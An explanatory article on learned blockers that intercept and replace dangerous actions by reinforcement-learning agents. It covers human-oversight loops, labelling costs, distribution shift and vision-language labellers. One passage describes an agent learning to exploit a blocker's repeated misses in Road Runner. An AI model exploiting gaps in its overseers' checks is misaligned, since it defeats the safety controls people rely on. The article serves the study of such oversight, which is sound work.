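# Learned classifiers that block dangerous actions in reinforcement learning

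## How a learned blocker works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. A learned blocker is a classifier that checks each action before the program takes it and replaces the ones it classes as dangerous. The classifier learns to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones by training on labelled examples, which usually come from a person who first does the blocking by hand.

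### Learning by trial and error

Researchers call the learning program the agent and everything it acts on the environment. At each step the agent reads the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, that is, the largest expected value of

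R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s_T and a_T those at the last step, and R is the reward function. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. A classifier learns from data that somebody has labelled, whereas the agent has only the rewards that follow its own actions, a contrast that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) draws in introducing the subject.

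In the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a standard practice task, the agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff. Suppose it uses Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. All the estimates start at 0, and each time the agent tries an action, its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards what the agent observed. One ordinary step lowers its estimate to −0.1. The estimate for stepping off the cliff stays at 0 until the agent does it, then drops to −10. If the agent has tried the other three moves from the starting square but has not yet fallen, stepping off the cliff has the highest estimate of the four.

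Q-learning is model-free, so the agent has no model of how its environment works and cannot deduce that a cliff is dangerous. An agent with a neural network can apply what it learns at one stretch of cliff to other stretches, but it still has to fall at least once to learn the danger.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They give no formula, so the overseer judges which actions qualify. If a car is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, but driving too slowly is just poor performance. A hazard is a state and proposed action that would together lead to a catastrophe. As William Saunders explained in amacfie's *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), a car that learns from penalties alone has to run people over many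 times before it learns not to.

Saunders and colleagues considered other ways around the problem. An agent could make its worst mistakes in simulation, but they judged it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent could start by copying a human demonstrator, though later trial-and-error training can bring dangerous behaviour back. A programmer could write rules against known dangers, but this works poorly where accidents take many forms. An agent that builds a model of its environment might foresee a harm it has never caused, much as chemists avoid dangerous compounds that have never hurt anyone. However, it would have to learn a good enough model from the safe parts of the environment alone.

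### One step of the blocking loop

Saunders and colleagues propose Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, a scheme in which an overseer receives the agent's actions before they reach the environment.

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The overseer looks at the pair (s, a) and decides whether it is a hazard.
3. If the pair is safe, a goes through to the environment and the agent receives the ordinary reward R(s, a).
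4. If the pair is a hazard, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward.

If an agent driving a car proposes to accelerate toward an occupied crossing, the overseer substitutes the fallback action a*, "brake". The car slows down, and the agent receives a large negative reward. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) specify, in a shorter version of the paper published under the same title, that this penalty replaces R(s, a*), the reward that the fallback action would have earned. Otherwise, the agent would attribute the reward for braking to its decision to accelerate.

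The fallback action prevents the harm at this step, and the penalty makes the agent less likely to propose the blocked action again. If there is only a penalty and no block, the agent receives it after the harm has already happened.

The overseer doesn't need access to the agent's inner workings. It intercepts only the agent's actions and the rewards that come back, so the method works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a blocker trained by watching one agent can guard another. The agent experiences the overseer as part of the environment, so it finds that pressing the accelerator at a crossing slows the car and brings a large penalty.

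### From a person to a classifier

The poster *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, January 2017) outlines the plan in three lines. A person blocks the agent's bad actions, a classifier learns to recognise them, and the classifier then takes over from the person. The poster also lists two problems, efficiency and robust generalisation, and Saunders and colleagues later encountered both.

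An agent may need 100 million steps to master a task, too many for anyone to watch, so the person watches only the beginning of training. Each pair (s, a) from this period is stored with a label recording whether the person blocked it. Training then pauses while the classifier learns to reproduce those decisions. Once it does well on labels held back for testing, it replaces the person, and the loop continues with the same four steps. In the Atari video-game experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the person oversaw training for about four and a half hours and the blocker for 12 to 24.

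The blocker then stays in place permanently, even if the agent has a safe record, because the agent keeps exploring and can forget what it learned about a danger.

The handover is plausible because the overseer's job is narrower than the agent's. Saunders pointed out in the interview with amacfie that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best action. The classifier therefore only has to learn which actions are unsafe, not how to do the task.

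The classifier has to learn the boundary between safe and dangerous actions from labels alone, unlike the person it replaces. A safety driver who has never seen a car head for a canal will still grab the wheel. A classifier has no such background knowledge, so it can recognize the danger only if its training examples include something similar enough. But it runs at machine speed, while a person can intervene only if the environment moves slowly enough.

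### Why a list of forbidden actions is not enough

The loop grew out of slightly earlier work that shares two of its authors. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes protocol programs, software that sits between an agent and its environment and lets a person alter the actions, states or rewards that pass between them. One of these programs prevents catastrophes. The paper illustrates it with a small grid containing pits of lava, where the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 200 points for entering lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person sends no action to the environment. The agent stays on its square and receives a reward of −200 or lower, without being told that a person intervened.

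The program also stores the blocked pair (s, a) in a table, so it can block the same move automatically next time. After the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once, the table is complete and the person can "retire", as Abel and colleagues put it. This is quite practical on a grid, where twenty-five squares with four moves each make a hundred pairs, and a person could fill in the table in an afternoon.

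The table does not work when states are images. The blocker that Saunders and colleagues built read colour frames of 105 by 80 pixels, or 25,200 numbers per frame. Changing a single pixel creates a new state with no entry in the table. The person would have to block the same danger again in every slightly different frame, and could never stop because new frames would keep appearing. Abel and colleagues therefore replace the table with a classifier in such settings. The program stores every state-action pair the agent visits, including safe ones, with the person's verdict. The classifier trains on this set and is then tested on examples it has not seen. If it fails, the person continues labelling.

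Some other method has to supply verdicts for states that nobody has labelled, and learning from examples is only one candidate. A computed shield, such as the one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives its verdicts from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement, by calculating the risk of every state-action pair. (Terms vary: Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "shield" for any module that rejects or changes unsafe actions before they reach the environment, which takes in learned blockers as well.)

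Unlike a table, a classifier can be wrong even about a pair that the person labeled correctly. Abel and colleagues prove a result about how much error is tolerable when an overseer works from estimates. Suppose the overseer estimates the long-run value of every action in every state, and no estimate is off by more than β. The overseer blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action is never blocked, because its own estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high, so its estimate is at most 2β below the highest. Any other action that passes also has an estimate within 2β of the highest. Since the estimates for that action and the best action can each be off by β, its true value is at most 4β below that of the best action.

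If the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, for example, the overseer blocks any action estimated to be more than 10 points worse than the best option. No action that is actually more than 20 points worse gets through, so a step into lava, at −200, is always blocked. Abel and colleagues state the bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers one action at a time, and small losses can add up over a long run. The more demanding condition is that the error bound β must hold in every state, which is not assured for a classifier trained on only some states.

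Their experiment on catastrophes does not test that condition. The agent played Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, in which exceeding a speed limit counted as the catastrophe. A short program, rather than a person, checked the speed. Over 16 trials, the unguarded agent learned to avoid high speeds and had nearly caught up with the guarded agent after 400,000 actions, but its total return over the whole period was around five times worse. So blocking did not visibly disturb learning, at least in a simple game. The check was exact, however, and it remains an open question what happens when a learned blocker makes mistakes.

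### Misses, false blocks and distribution shift

A robot vacuum cleaner in a house with a staircase might use a blocker that classifies the camera image before each forward move and either allows the move or stops it. If the blocker allows a move that takes the vacuum over the top step, that is a miss, or false negative. If it stops the vacuum at the edge of a dark rug, which looks a little like a drop, that is a false block, or false positive. A miss is worse because it could break the vacuum or injure a toddler at the foot of the stairs, while a false block leaves the rug dusty.

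The classifier gives each action a danger score, for example between 0 and 1, and the blocker stops any action that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 forward moves would take the vacuum over the edge. With a threshold of 0.5, the blocker might stop 8 of those 10 and 5 harmless moves, making two misses and five false blocks. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 might catch all 10 but also stop 60 harmless moves. This reduces misses at the expense of more false blocks, without improving the classifier itself. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, which uses a spam filter as its example, warns that a 50 per cent threshold can work poorly when one class is rare or one kind of error does more harm than the other. Both conditions apply near a staircase, where few moves lead to a fall and a fall does more harm than an unnecessary stop. Human overseers also make both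 kinds of error, but nobody can set their caution to an exact threshold.

Suppose the blocker was trained on a week of labels, collected in daylight while the vacuum was still learning to navigate the living room. A month later, the vacuum navigates that room well and moves on to the upstairs landing at night, where the stairs are carpeted. The images no longer resemble those in the training set, so the blocker's scores may no longer separate stairs from rugs. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use. It can have an outside cause, such as someone moving the vacuum to another house. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own progress also causes it, because an agent that learns reaches new places and proposes new actions.

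That undermines the test that the handover depends on. The held-back labels come from the same week as the training labels, so a blocker can pass with no errors and still be unreliable on the landing. Abel and colleagues noted at the outset that preventing every catastrophe requires strong guarantees about how the classifier generalises, and the usual guarantees depend on the examples continuing to come from the same distribution.

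## Deciding what counts as dangerous and labelling examples

Someone has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes before examples can be labelled. Saunders and colleagues leave this to the overseer's judgement, which helps when the rule is hard to state. For example, a driving instructor can step in at the right moment without being able to define a dangerous lane change. But if the overseer becomes stricter halfway through, the training set will contain examples labelled by two different standards.

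Other researchers first write down what counts as dangerous. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a named object, such as a wine bottle. The arm failed if it touched, moved, tilted or toppled the bottle, even by pushing something else into it. A bottle lying on its side still counted as a failure after the arm had moved away.

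Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, labelled danger earlier, before the agent fell. They paid contractors to score clips of an agent walking on a platform, and told them to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. A classifier trained on such labels can react a step or two late and still prevent a fall. It also produces more false blocks, because a walk near the edge that would have ended safely counts as dangerous.

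### Dangers that the last action can avert

Saunders and colleagues call a danger locally avoidable if the agent can avert it by changing the action just before it. Their example is a game of Pong in which the agent's paddle must never enter a strip at the bottom of the screen. The agent can always move the paddle up just before it would enter the strip, so someone watching can prevent every violation.

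Blocking the last action before the agent loses a point, however, often changes nothing, because the paddle is already too far away to reach the ball. The decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

The kind of danger affects what the labeller has to know. For the forbidden strip, the labeller needs no skill at Pong, only the ability to see that the paddle is about to enter and to name one action that prevents it. For the lost point, the labeller would have to find when the point became impossible to save, which takes a good player and perhaps a guess about the opponent. Driving involves both kinds of danger. A car can brake for a pedestrian at the last moment, but a driver who enters an icy bend too fast may have no safe action left. Saunders and colleagues expected their method to be more useful for dangers that can be avoided at the last moment.

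### The 2017 Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games. Since no real harm can occur in a video game, they chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes:

- In Pong, the paddle enters the strip at the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots the barriers that protect it.
- In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's character, the agent loses a life on the first level.

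"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) uses only dangers that the agent can avoid by changing its actions shortly beforehand. In Pong and Space Invaders, the dangers were also chosen to be simple for a classifier to learn.

Two of the authors oversaw the first four and a half hours of each game. They slowed the game down so that they could intervene in time. Their blocker was a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, with a threshold intended to let no catastrophe through, even if it caused false blocks. The blocker then took over from them for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

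Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, which did not meet the goal of no catastrophes.

The researchers also trained agents by penalising them for each catastrophe without blocking any actions. These agents did far better than unguarded ones but never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in a game.

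The shorter version of the paper that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 reports only Pong and Space Invaders, so the classifier's record looks perfect. The full results show that a classifier could take over from a person when the danger was simple and visible on the screen. It also helped that all three dangers could occur from the start of the game, while the overseers were still watching. If the catastrophe had been a death on the second level of Road Runner, the overseers would have had to keep watching until the agent reached that level.

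### Labels from people, simulators and existing records

A human overseer who labels actions live judges each one before its outcome, so nobody has to cause an accident to obtain an example of a dangerous action. However, the overseer can only label actions that the agent happens to try.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier it learned to stay to the left of it. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, so the overseer had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours of labelling. Instead, they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, and labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours. This solution requires control over where an episode starts, which is easy in a game but impossible in some real situations,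 such as a car in the middle of a skid.

Examples of danger also become rarer as the agent improves. In Pong, the overseers labelled 120 catastrophes, about one for every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Most of the useful labels therefore come from early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes.

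Researchers can let an agent cause any number of accidents in a simulator, which records each one. Tabbara and colleagues placed a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book near the likely path of a simulated robot arm. They ran an existing robot policy with no safeguard and collected 5,000 trajectories, of which 88.6 per cent contained at least one violation. They logged the arm's distance from each obstacle at every step. The dataset has about 1.5 million state-action pairs and took roughly five days to generate on a single graphics processor.

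Simulator labels are exact, but only for what the program can measure. Tabbara and colleagues point out that some failures cannot be measured as a distance, such as destabilising a stack or putting a heavy item on a fragile surface. The log also records the outcome, whereas a blocker must be trained on the action that led to it. If the danger is locally avoidable, a researcher can move the label back by one step. The right step is harder to find when a bottle wobbles for a while before it falls. Frames that show the bottle already on its side are not useful as hazard examples, because no action can still prevent the fall.

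Existing records, such as accident logs or recordings of people at work, contain examples of real failures that can be used without causing new ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, mention past failures as possible training data for a model of the environment. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording people at tasks they already do, which would add no new accidents. Neither group tried this, so there is little evidence on how well it works. Records may also lack enough detail. Tabbara and colleagues generated their own dataset because they knew of no existing robot manipulation dataset with enough information to label single frames reliably.

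### Labels on imagined behaviour

A person can also judge accidents that have never happened. Reddy and colleagues, at Berkeley and DeepMind, developed a method for this, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). It teaches an agent a whole task rather than training a separate blocker, but its labels include an "unsafe" class that a blocker could also use.

1. A model learns from recorded behaviour to predict how the environment responds to each action.
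2. A program uses this model to generate imagined trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A group of classifiers trains on the labels, and the process repeats from step 2 until the person is satisfied.

The program does not generate trajectories at random. It searches for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

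J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the learned model, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is 0, the program may produce impossible scenes. If λ is very large, it stays close to what the model considers realistic.

Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. One favours trajectories on which the classifiers disagree, and another favours those unlike anything the person has already labelled. A third favours trajectories with a high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the classifiers wrongly rate as good. The fourth favours those with a low predicted reward, which adds unsafe examples to a training set that would otherwise contain few.

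In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Methods that labelled only real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. However, the researchers designed the task to produce this contrast, and a program labelled the examples in place of a person. The best setting of λ depended on the task. The trap task needed λ = 0, while a car-racing game worked best with realistic trajectories.

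Rahtz and colleagues then tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional environment, where the agent collected apples on a platform with no walls. Twenty contractors first explored the platform for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere without falling off. The researchers trained the model of the environment on these 160 hours of play. Contractors then needed only another ten hours to score 700 clips generated by the model, moment by moment.

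ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls over the whole of training than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring, which the researchers had not tried very hard to prevent. When the researchers repeated the process without any trajectories that contained a fall, the final agent was about as safe, so people could teach the agent to avoid accidents even when the model had not been trained on any. But the ReQueST agent was worse at the task, eating two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three.

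The method depends on people being able to explore safely, which is a problem for tasks such as flying a helicopter. It also relies on danger being visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The scene looks the same until the robot lets go, so no earlier image shows the danger approaching. A blocker has an advantage here because it receives the proposed action as well as the image, and the dangerous action is opening the gripper. It would still need examples of drops, perhaps with plastic cups.

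The quality of the imagined clips also limits the accuracy of the labels. Contractors had instructions to score a clip 0 when it became too blurry to understand, so any fall hidden by the blur received a neutral score.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. If such models were reliable, a person could write "avoid the wine bottle" and have a model label a million frames, then change the definition of danger by editing that instruction.

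Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models in August 2026 on 500 frames from their dataset. Half of the frames showed a failure, according to the simulator's logs. Each model received two camera views, the name of the object to avoid and a description of what counted as a failure.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Failures detected (of 250) | Safe frames labelled as failures (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
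| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 141 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 132 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 138 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 83 | 13 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 214 | 161 |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 53.6% | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.4% | 75 | 63 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 50.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 50.6% | 3 | 0 |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate model missed 109 of the 250 failures. Five models labelled almost every frame as safe and still scored about 50 per cent, because half the frames were safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures but also raised false alarms on most safe frames.

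Showing the models ten frames in a row did not help. The best accuracy on these short sequences was 54.7 per cent. Models that called every sequence safe scored 31.5 per cent, so calling every sequence a failure would have scored 68.5 per cent, higher than any of the eleven models. Part of the problem is basic perception. When Tabbara and colleagues asked which object was closest to the gripper, Gemini was right 73 per cent of the time and no other model exceeded 53 per cent.

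These results would look worse on a realistic training set, where failures are rare. Suppose Gemini labelled 20,000 frames containing 120 hazards, roughly the proportion in Pong, with the same error rates as in the test. It would find about 68 of the hazards and miss 52. It would also label about 950 safe frames as hazards, so only one in fifteen of its hazard labels would be correct.

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that vision-language models may be useful as a source of rough labels but are not yet reliable enough to define failure for a safety filter. They instead trained their own filter, which takes its safety rule as a sentence, on distances from the simulator. The test covers contact and toppling, which a simulator can already detect, but not failures such as placing something heavy on a fragile surface, where a vision-language model would be most valuable.

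### Rare hazards and wrong labels

With 120 hazards in 20,000 frames, a classifier that labels every frame safe is 99.4 per cent accurate but blocks none of the hazards. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards labelling everything safe, because it minimises average error and nearly all examples are safe.

Rahtz and colleagues saw the effect of rare examples when they replaced the detailed scores with the three simple labels. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one consistently. A classifier that has to recognise rare hazards faces the same difficulty, although the rare event here was a success.

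One remedy is to give the rare examples more weight. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave the dangerous examples the same total weight as the safe ones. Rahtz and colleagues built each training batch in fixed proportions, with 30 per cent of the examples showing the agent close to a hazard. They divided their test data in the same way, since a random split could have left no examples of a rare event for testing. But weighting adds no new information. If all 120 hazards show the paddle approaching from the same side, the classifier still has no examples from the other side. Changing the start positions, or searching for unsafe trajectories as ReQueST does, provides new examples.

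Labelling mistakes also do more damage when hazards are rare. If a set of 20,000 frames contains 120 real hazards, an overseer who wrongly marks 1 per cent of the safe frames as dangerous adds about 200 false ones. If the overseer instead misses 12 hazards, the classifier loses a tenth of its examples of danger and learns that those 12 situations are safe. Giving the safe and dangerous groups equal total weight makes each hazard label count about 165 times as much as a safe label, even when it is wrong.

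Researchers can use the classifier to find labelling mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues trained a small model on the contractors' scores, looked at the clips where its predictions differed most from the scores, corrected the errors and trained it again. They repeated this until they found no more problems. Saunders and colleagues also reviewed frames where the blocker's prediction differed from the label. In Road Runner, 20 minutes of corrections followed by retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

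This kind of check works for occasional mistakes, because a wrong label stands out among similar examples with correct ones. It is much less likely to reveal a danger that the overseer overlooks every time, because those labels are consistent with each other, so the classifier learns them easily and its predictions match them.

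## The cost of human labels, and keeping a person in the loop

Collecting labels takes much longer than correcting them, because a person has to watch the agent until it has attempted enough dangerous actions to train a blocker. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take years for some other Atari games.

### The time-cost formula

The overseer labels every observation, meaning a state and the action the agent proposes in it, until the training set is large enough. If there are N_all observations and each takes t_human seconds on average, the total time C is

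C = t_human × N_all

Most observations are safe, so hazards are usually what the training set lacks. It is therefore more useful to write the formula in terms of hazards. Let N_cat be the number of hazards the blocker needs in its training set, and ρ (rho) the number of observations the overseer looks at for each hazard seen. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the overseers spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, saw one hazard in every 166 observations and labelled 120 hazards. The work therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which is a little over two minutes per hazard.

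If the agent had instead avoided the forbidden strip from the start and proposed a hazard only once in 100,000 observations, a person would have had to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 111 days around the clock, or 22 hours per hazard.

Some hazards also take the agent a long time to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms, some with ledges. If walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe, the overseer has to keep watching until the agent has found all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues thought this might take the agents of 2017 about 100 million frames. They put the fastest possible human pace at 0.1 seconds per observation, so the overseer would need at least 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 hours. At the pace of the Pong overseers, it would take 22,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time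 work.

| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations | Total time | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 0.8 | 19,920 | 4.4 hours | less than 1 |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the strip | 0.8 | 12 million | 2,667 hours | 333 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.1 | 100 million | 2,778 hours | 347 |

### Why a safer agent makes a blocker more expensive

The two Pong cases differ only in ρ. In both, the blocker needs 120 hazards and the overseer works at the same pace, but the careful agent takes 600 times as long to encounter them. Anything that makes an agent safer before labelling begins, such as practice in a simulator or copying a careful demonstrator, also makes hazards slower to collect.

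An agent that learns quickly can either shorten or lengthen the time a human must oversee it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it would reach all the rooms sooner, so the overseer could leave earlier. In Pong, it would learn to avoid the strip sooner and might stop proposing dangerous actions before the overseer had seen 120 of them.

Even a careful agent needs a blocker. An agent that proposes one hazardous action per 100,000 observations still proposes about 1,000 of them in 100 million. An agent can also become less careful. After the agent trained by Saunders and colleagues had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

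Labeling early, while the agent is still clumsy, and keeping the labels therefore takes the least human effort. A blocker trained on those labels can later guard a skilled agent, though distribution shift could make it less reliable.

### A permanent overseer or a trained blocker

A team could also have a person watch the agent permanently instead of using a blocker. The hours of human work grow with every step the agent takes. Watching 100 million steps at 0.8 seconds each takes 22,000 hours, and every new agent trained for that long takes another 22,000. The Pong blocker needed 4.4 hours of labels, and the researchers could reuse it while they tried different learning algorithms.

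A blocker is also much faster than a human overseer. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, timed a classifier that checks images from a drone's camera. Each check took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds on average, depending on how the program compressed the image. The Pong overseers took more than 30 times as long as the slowest of these, in a game that the researchers had slowed down for them. Slowing the environment isn't always possible, and where it is, the agent may learn too slowly to be useful.

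A person watching a careful agent will have trouble staying attentive. At one hazard in 100,000 observations, the overseer would sit through nearly three eight-hour shifts between hazards and then have to react within a single step. Saunders and colleagues did not measure attention under these conditions. The closest evidence is their Road Runner data, where two researchers who knew exactly what to look for still mislabelled enough frames in a few hours to weaken the blocker badly. The agent was untrained and often got into trouble, so these errors are weak evidence about boredom, but they do show that human overseers make mistakes even over a short period.

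People also disagree about what is safe. Feldman and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier on each of two people's labels and checking whether it catches the failures the other person flagged. If not, the two people probably have different standards, and the robot can avoid whatever either classifier flags.

A person's main advantage over a learned blocker is still that they can recognise a danger nobody has labelled. A blocker that misses a dangerous action will miss it every time it receives the same input, so an agent that gains reward from the action can learn to repeat it, as happened with an early blocker in Road Runner. A person's lapses are harder to exploit because they are less predictable, and a person who has seen one accident will watch for another.

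### Reducing the number of hours

Deliberately looking for hazards lowers ρ. For future work, Saunders and colleagues suggest an agent that explores aggressively at first, or one that has learned in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. If half of all observations in Pong had been hazards, ρ would have been 2 and the overseers would have seen 120 hazards in just over three minutes. The time saved would be smaller in practice, because the blocker also needs a varied set of safe examples. The overseer still has to catch all 120 hazards, and has less time to recover from a mistake when they come in quick succession.

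An overseer could also explain what makes an action dangerous, which might reduce N_cat, the number of hazards needed to train the blocker. If each explanation took 30 seconds, a hazard in Pong would take 163 seconds instead of 133, so explanations would save time only if they cut the number of hazards needed from 120 to 97 or fewer. With the careful agent, a hazard already takes 22 hours, so another 30 seconds would make almost no difference. Saunders and colleagues proposed using explanations but did not test the idea. *OHP-RL* (2026), which uses real robot arms, also tries to learn more from each intervention. It treats interventions as evidence of how the person prefers the robot to behave, and reports that people had to intervene less.

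The largest potential saving comes from asking for help only in unfamiliar states. If a person looks at only a fraction f of the observations, the formula becomes

C = t_human × f × ρ × N_cat

For the careful Pong agent, f would have to be about 1 in 600 to reduce 111 days back to 4.4 hours. In Montezuma's Revenge, the overseer could take a break while the agent moved around rooms it had already visited, and return when the agent was about to enter a new one.

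However, a program then has to decide when to call the person. Whenever a new kind of hazard appears, it must either block the action itself or make sure the person is watching. It therefore has to recognise unfamiliarity instead of danger, and disagreement among several classifiers is one possible signal of that. Where stopping does no harm, the person doesn't have to be on standby, because the program can block any unfamiliar action and send it to them to judge later.

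### Starting from a learned model

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to make each label more useful by changing the agent that the overseer watches. Their agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward. To choose an action, it generates random action sequences, predicts each one's total reward with the model, and takes the first action of the best sequence.

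A person blocks dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps at the start, and a blocker trained on those decisions takes over for the rest of training. A model-based agent acts for the first 200 episodes. It is then replaced by a model-free agent that has first learned from its successful runs.

The researchers used two small environments, a grid of sixteen squares with fire to avoid and an island with water to avoid, which the agent saw as an image of 32 by 32 pixels. On the island, they compared blockers trained on labels from the model-based agent with blockers trained on labels from an ordinary model-free agent:

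| Steps labelled | Model-based: accuracy | Model-based: hazards caught | Model-free: accuracy | Model-free: hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 57% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The model-based blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps was slightly more accurate than the model-free one trained on 2,000, and both caught every hazard in the test. The model-based method therefore needed roughly half as many labels. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the model-based agent moves more randomly, which gives the blocker a better mix of examples. Small differences in the table are unreliable, since the model-based blocker caught fewer hazards with 750 labelled steps than with 500.

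They then trained agents with blockers that had learned from 1,000 steps. On the island, their agent entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for the model-free agent. On the grid, the figures were 7 and 54. Part of the improvement came from the agent itself, which had 100 catastrophes on the island without a blocker, compared with 188 for the model-free agent.

The 22 catastrophes happened even though the blocker had caught every hazard in the test. Prakash and colleagues point out that a blocker is hard to train for states the agent has never visited. It is also unclear whether the saving would carry over to larger environments, because the grid has only 64 combinations of square and move, few enough for a person to list all the dangerous ones in a table.

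### Labelling whole runs

Feldman and colleagues ask even less of the person, who watches a robot and stops the run if it becomes unsafe, but doesn't have to judge every step or choose a fallback action. The program stores the state in which the person stopped each unsafe run. Later, while the robot is working, the program calculates the distance from the current state to the nearest stored failure and subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state. It raises an alarm if the result is at or below a cutoff r.

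To set the cutoff, they use a statistical method called conformal prediction. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable miss rate. The program scores each of the N stored failures as if it were new, by comparing it with the other failures and the safe states. It then sorts these N scores from smallest to largest and sets r to the score in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 25 failures and a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. If the next failure comes from the same distribution as the first 25, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls beyond the 24th and raises no alarm is at most 2 in 26, or 7.7 per cent.

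With N failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). That is 3.8 per cent with 25 failures, and guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 would take 999.

In the first experiment, a simulated drone flew across a room with obstacles it did not know about, and crashed in 52 per cent of runs. The simulator labelled 25 crashes automatically. The drone then made 50 test flights with an alarm that ended the flight when it sounded, and it never crashed.

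In the second experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. In a third experiment, a researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52. The team used these labels to make a real drone fly more cautiously on 30 test flights.

The formula for human time still applies, with runs in place of single observations. The researcher watched 4.4 flights per failure in the gate experiment and 1.9 in the one that led to the real flights. These numbers are low because the drones failed often. If a drone failed once in 1,000 flights, someone would have to watch about 25,000 flights to find 25 failures, so labeling takes longer for safer robots here too.

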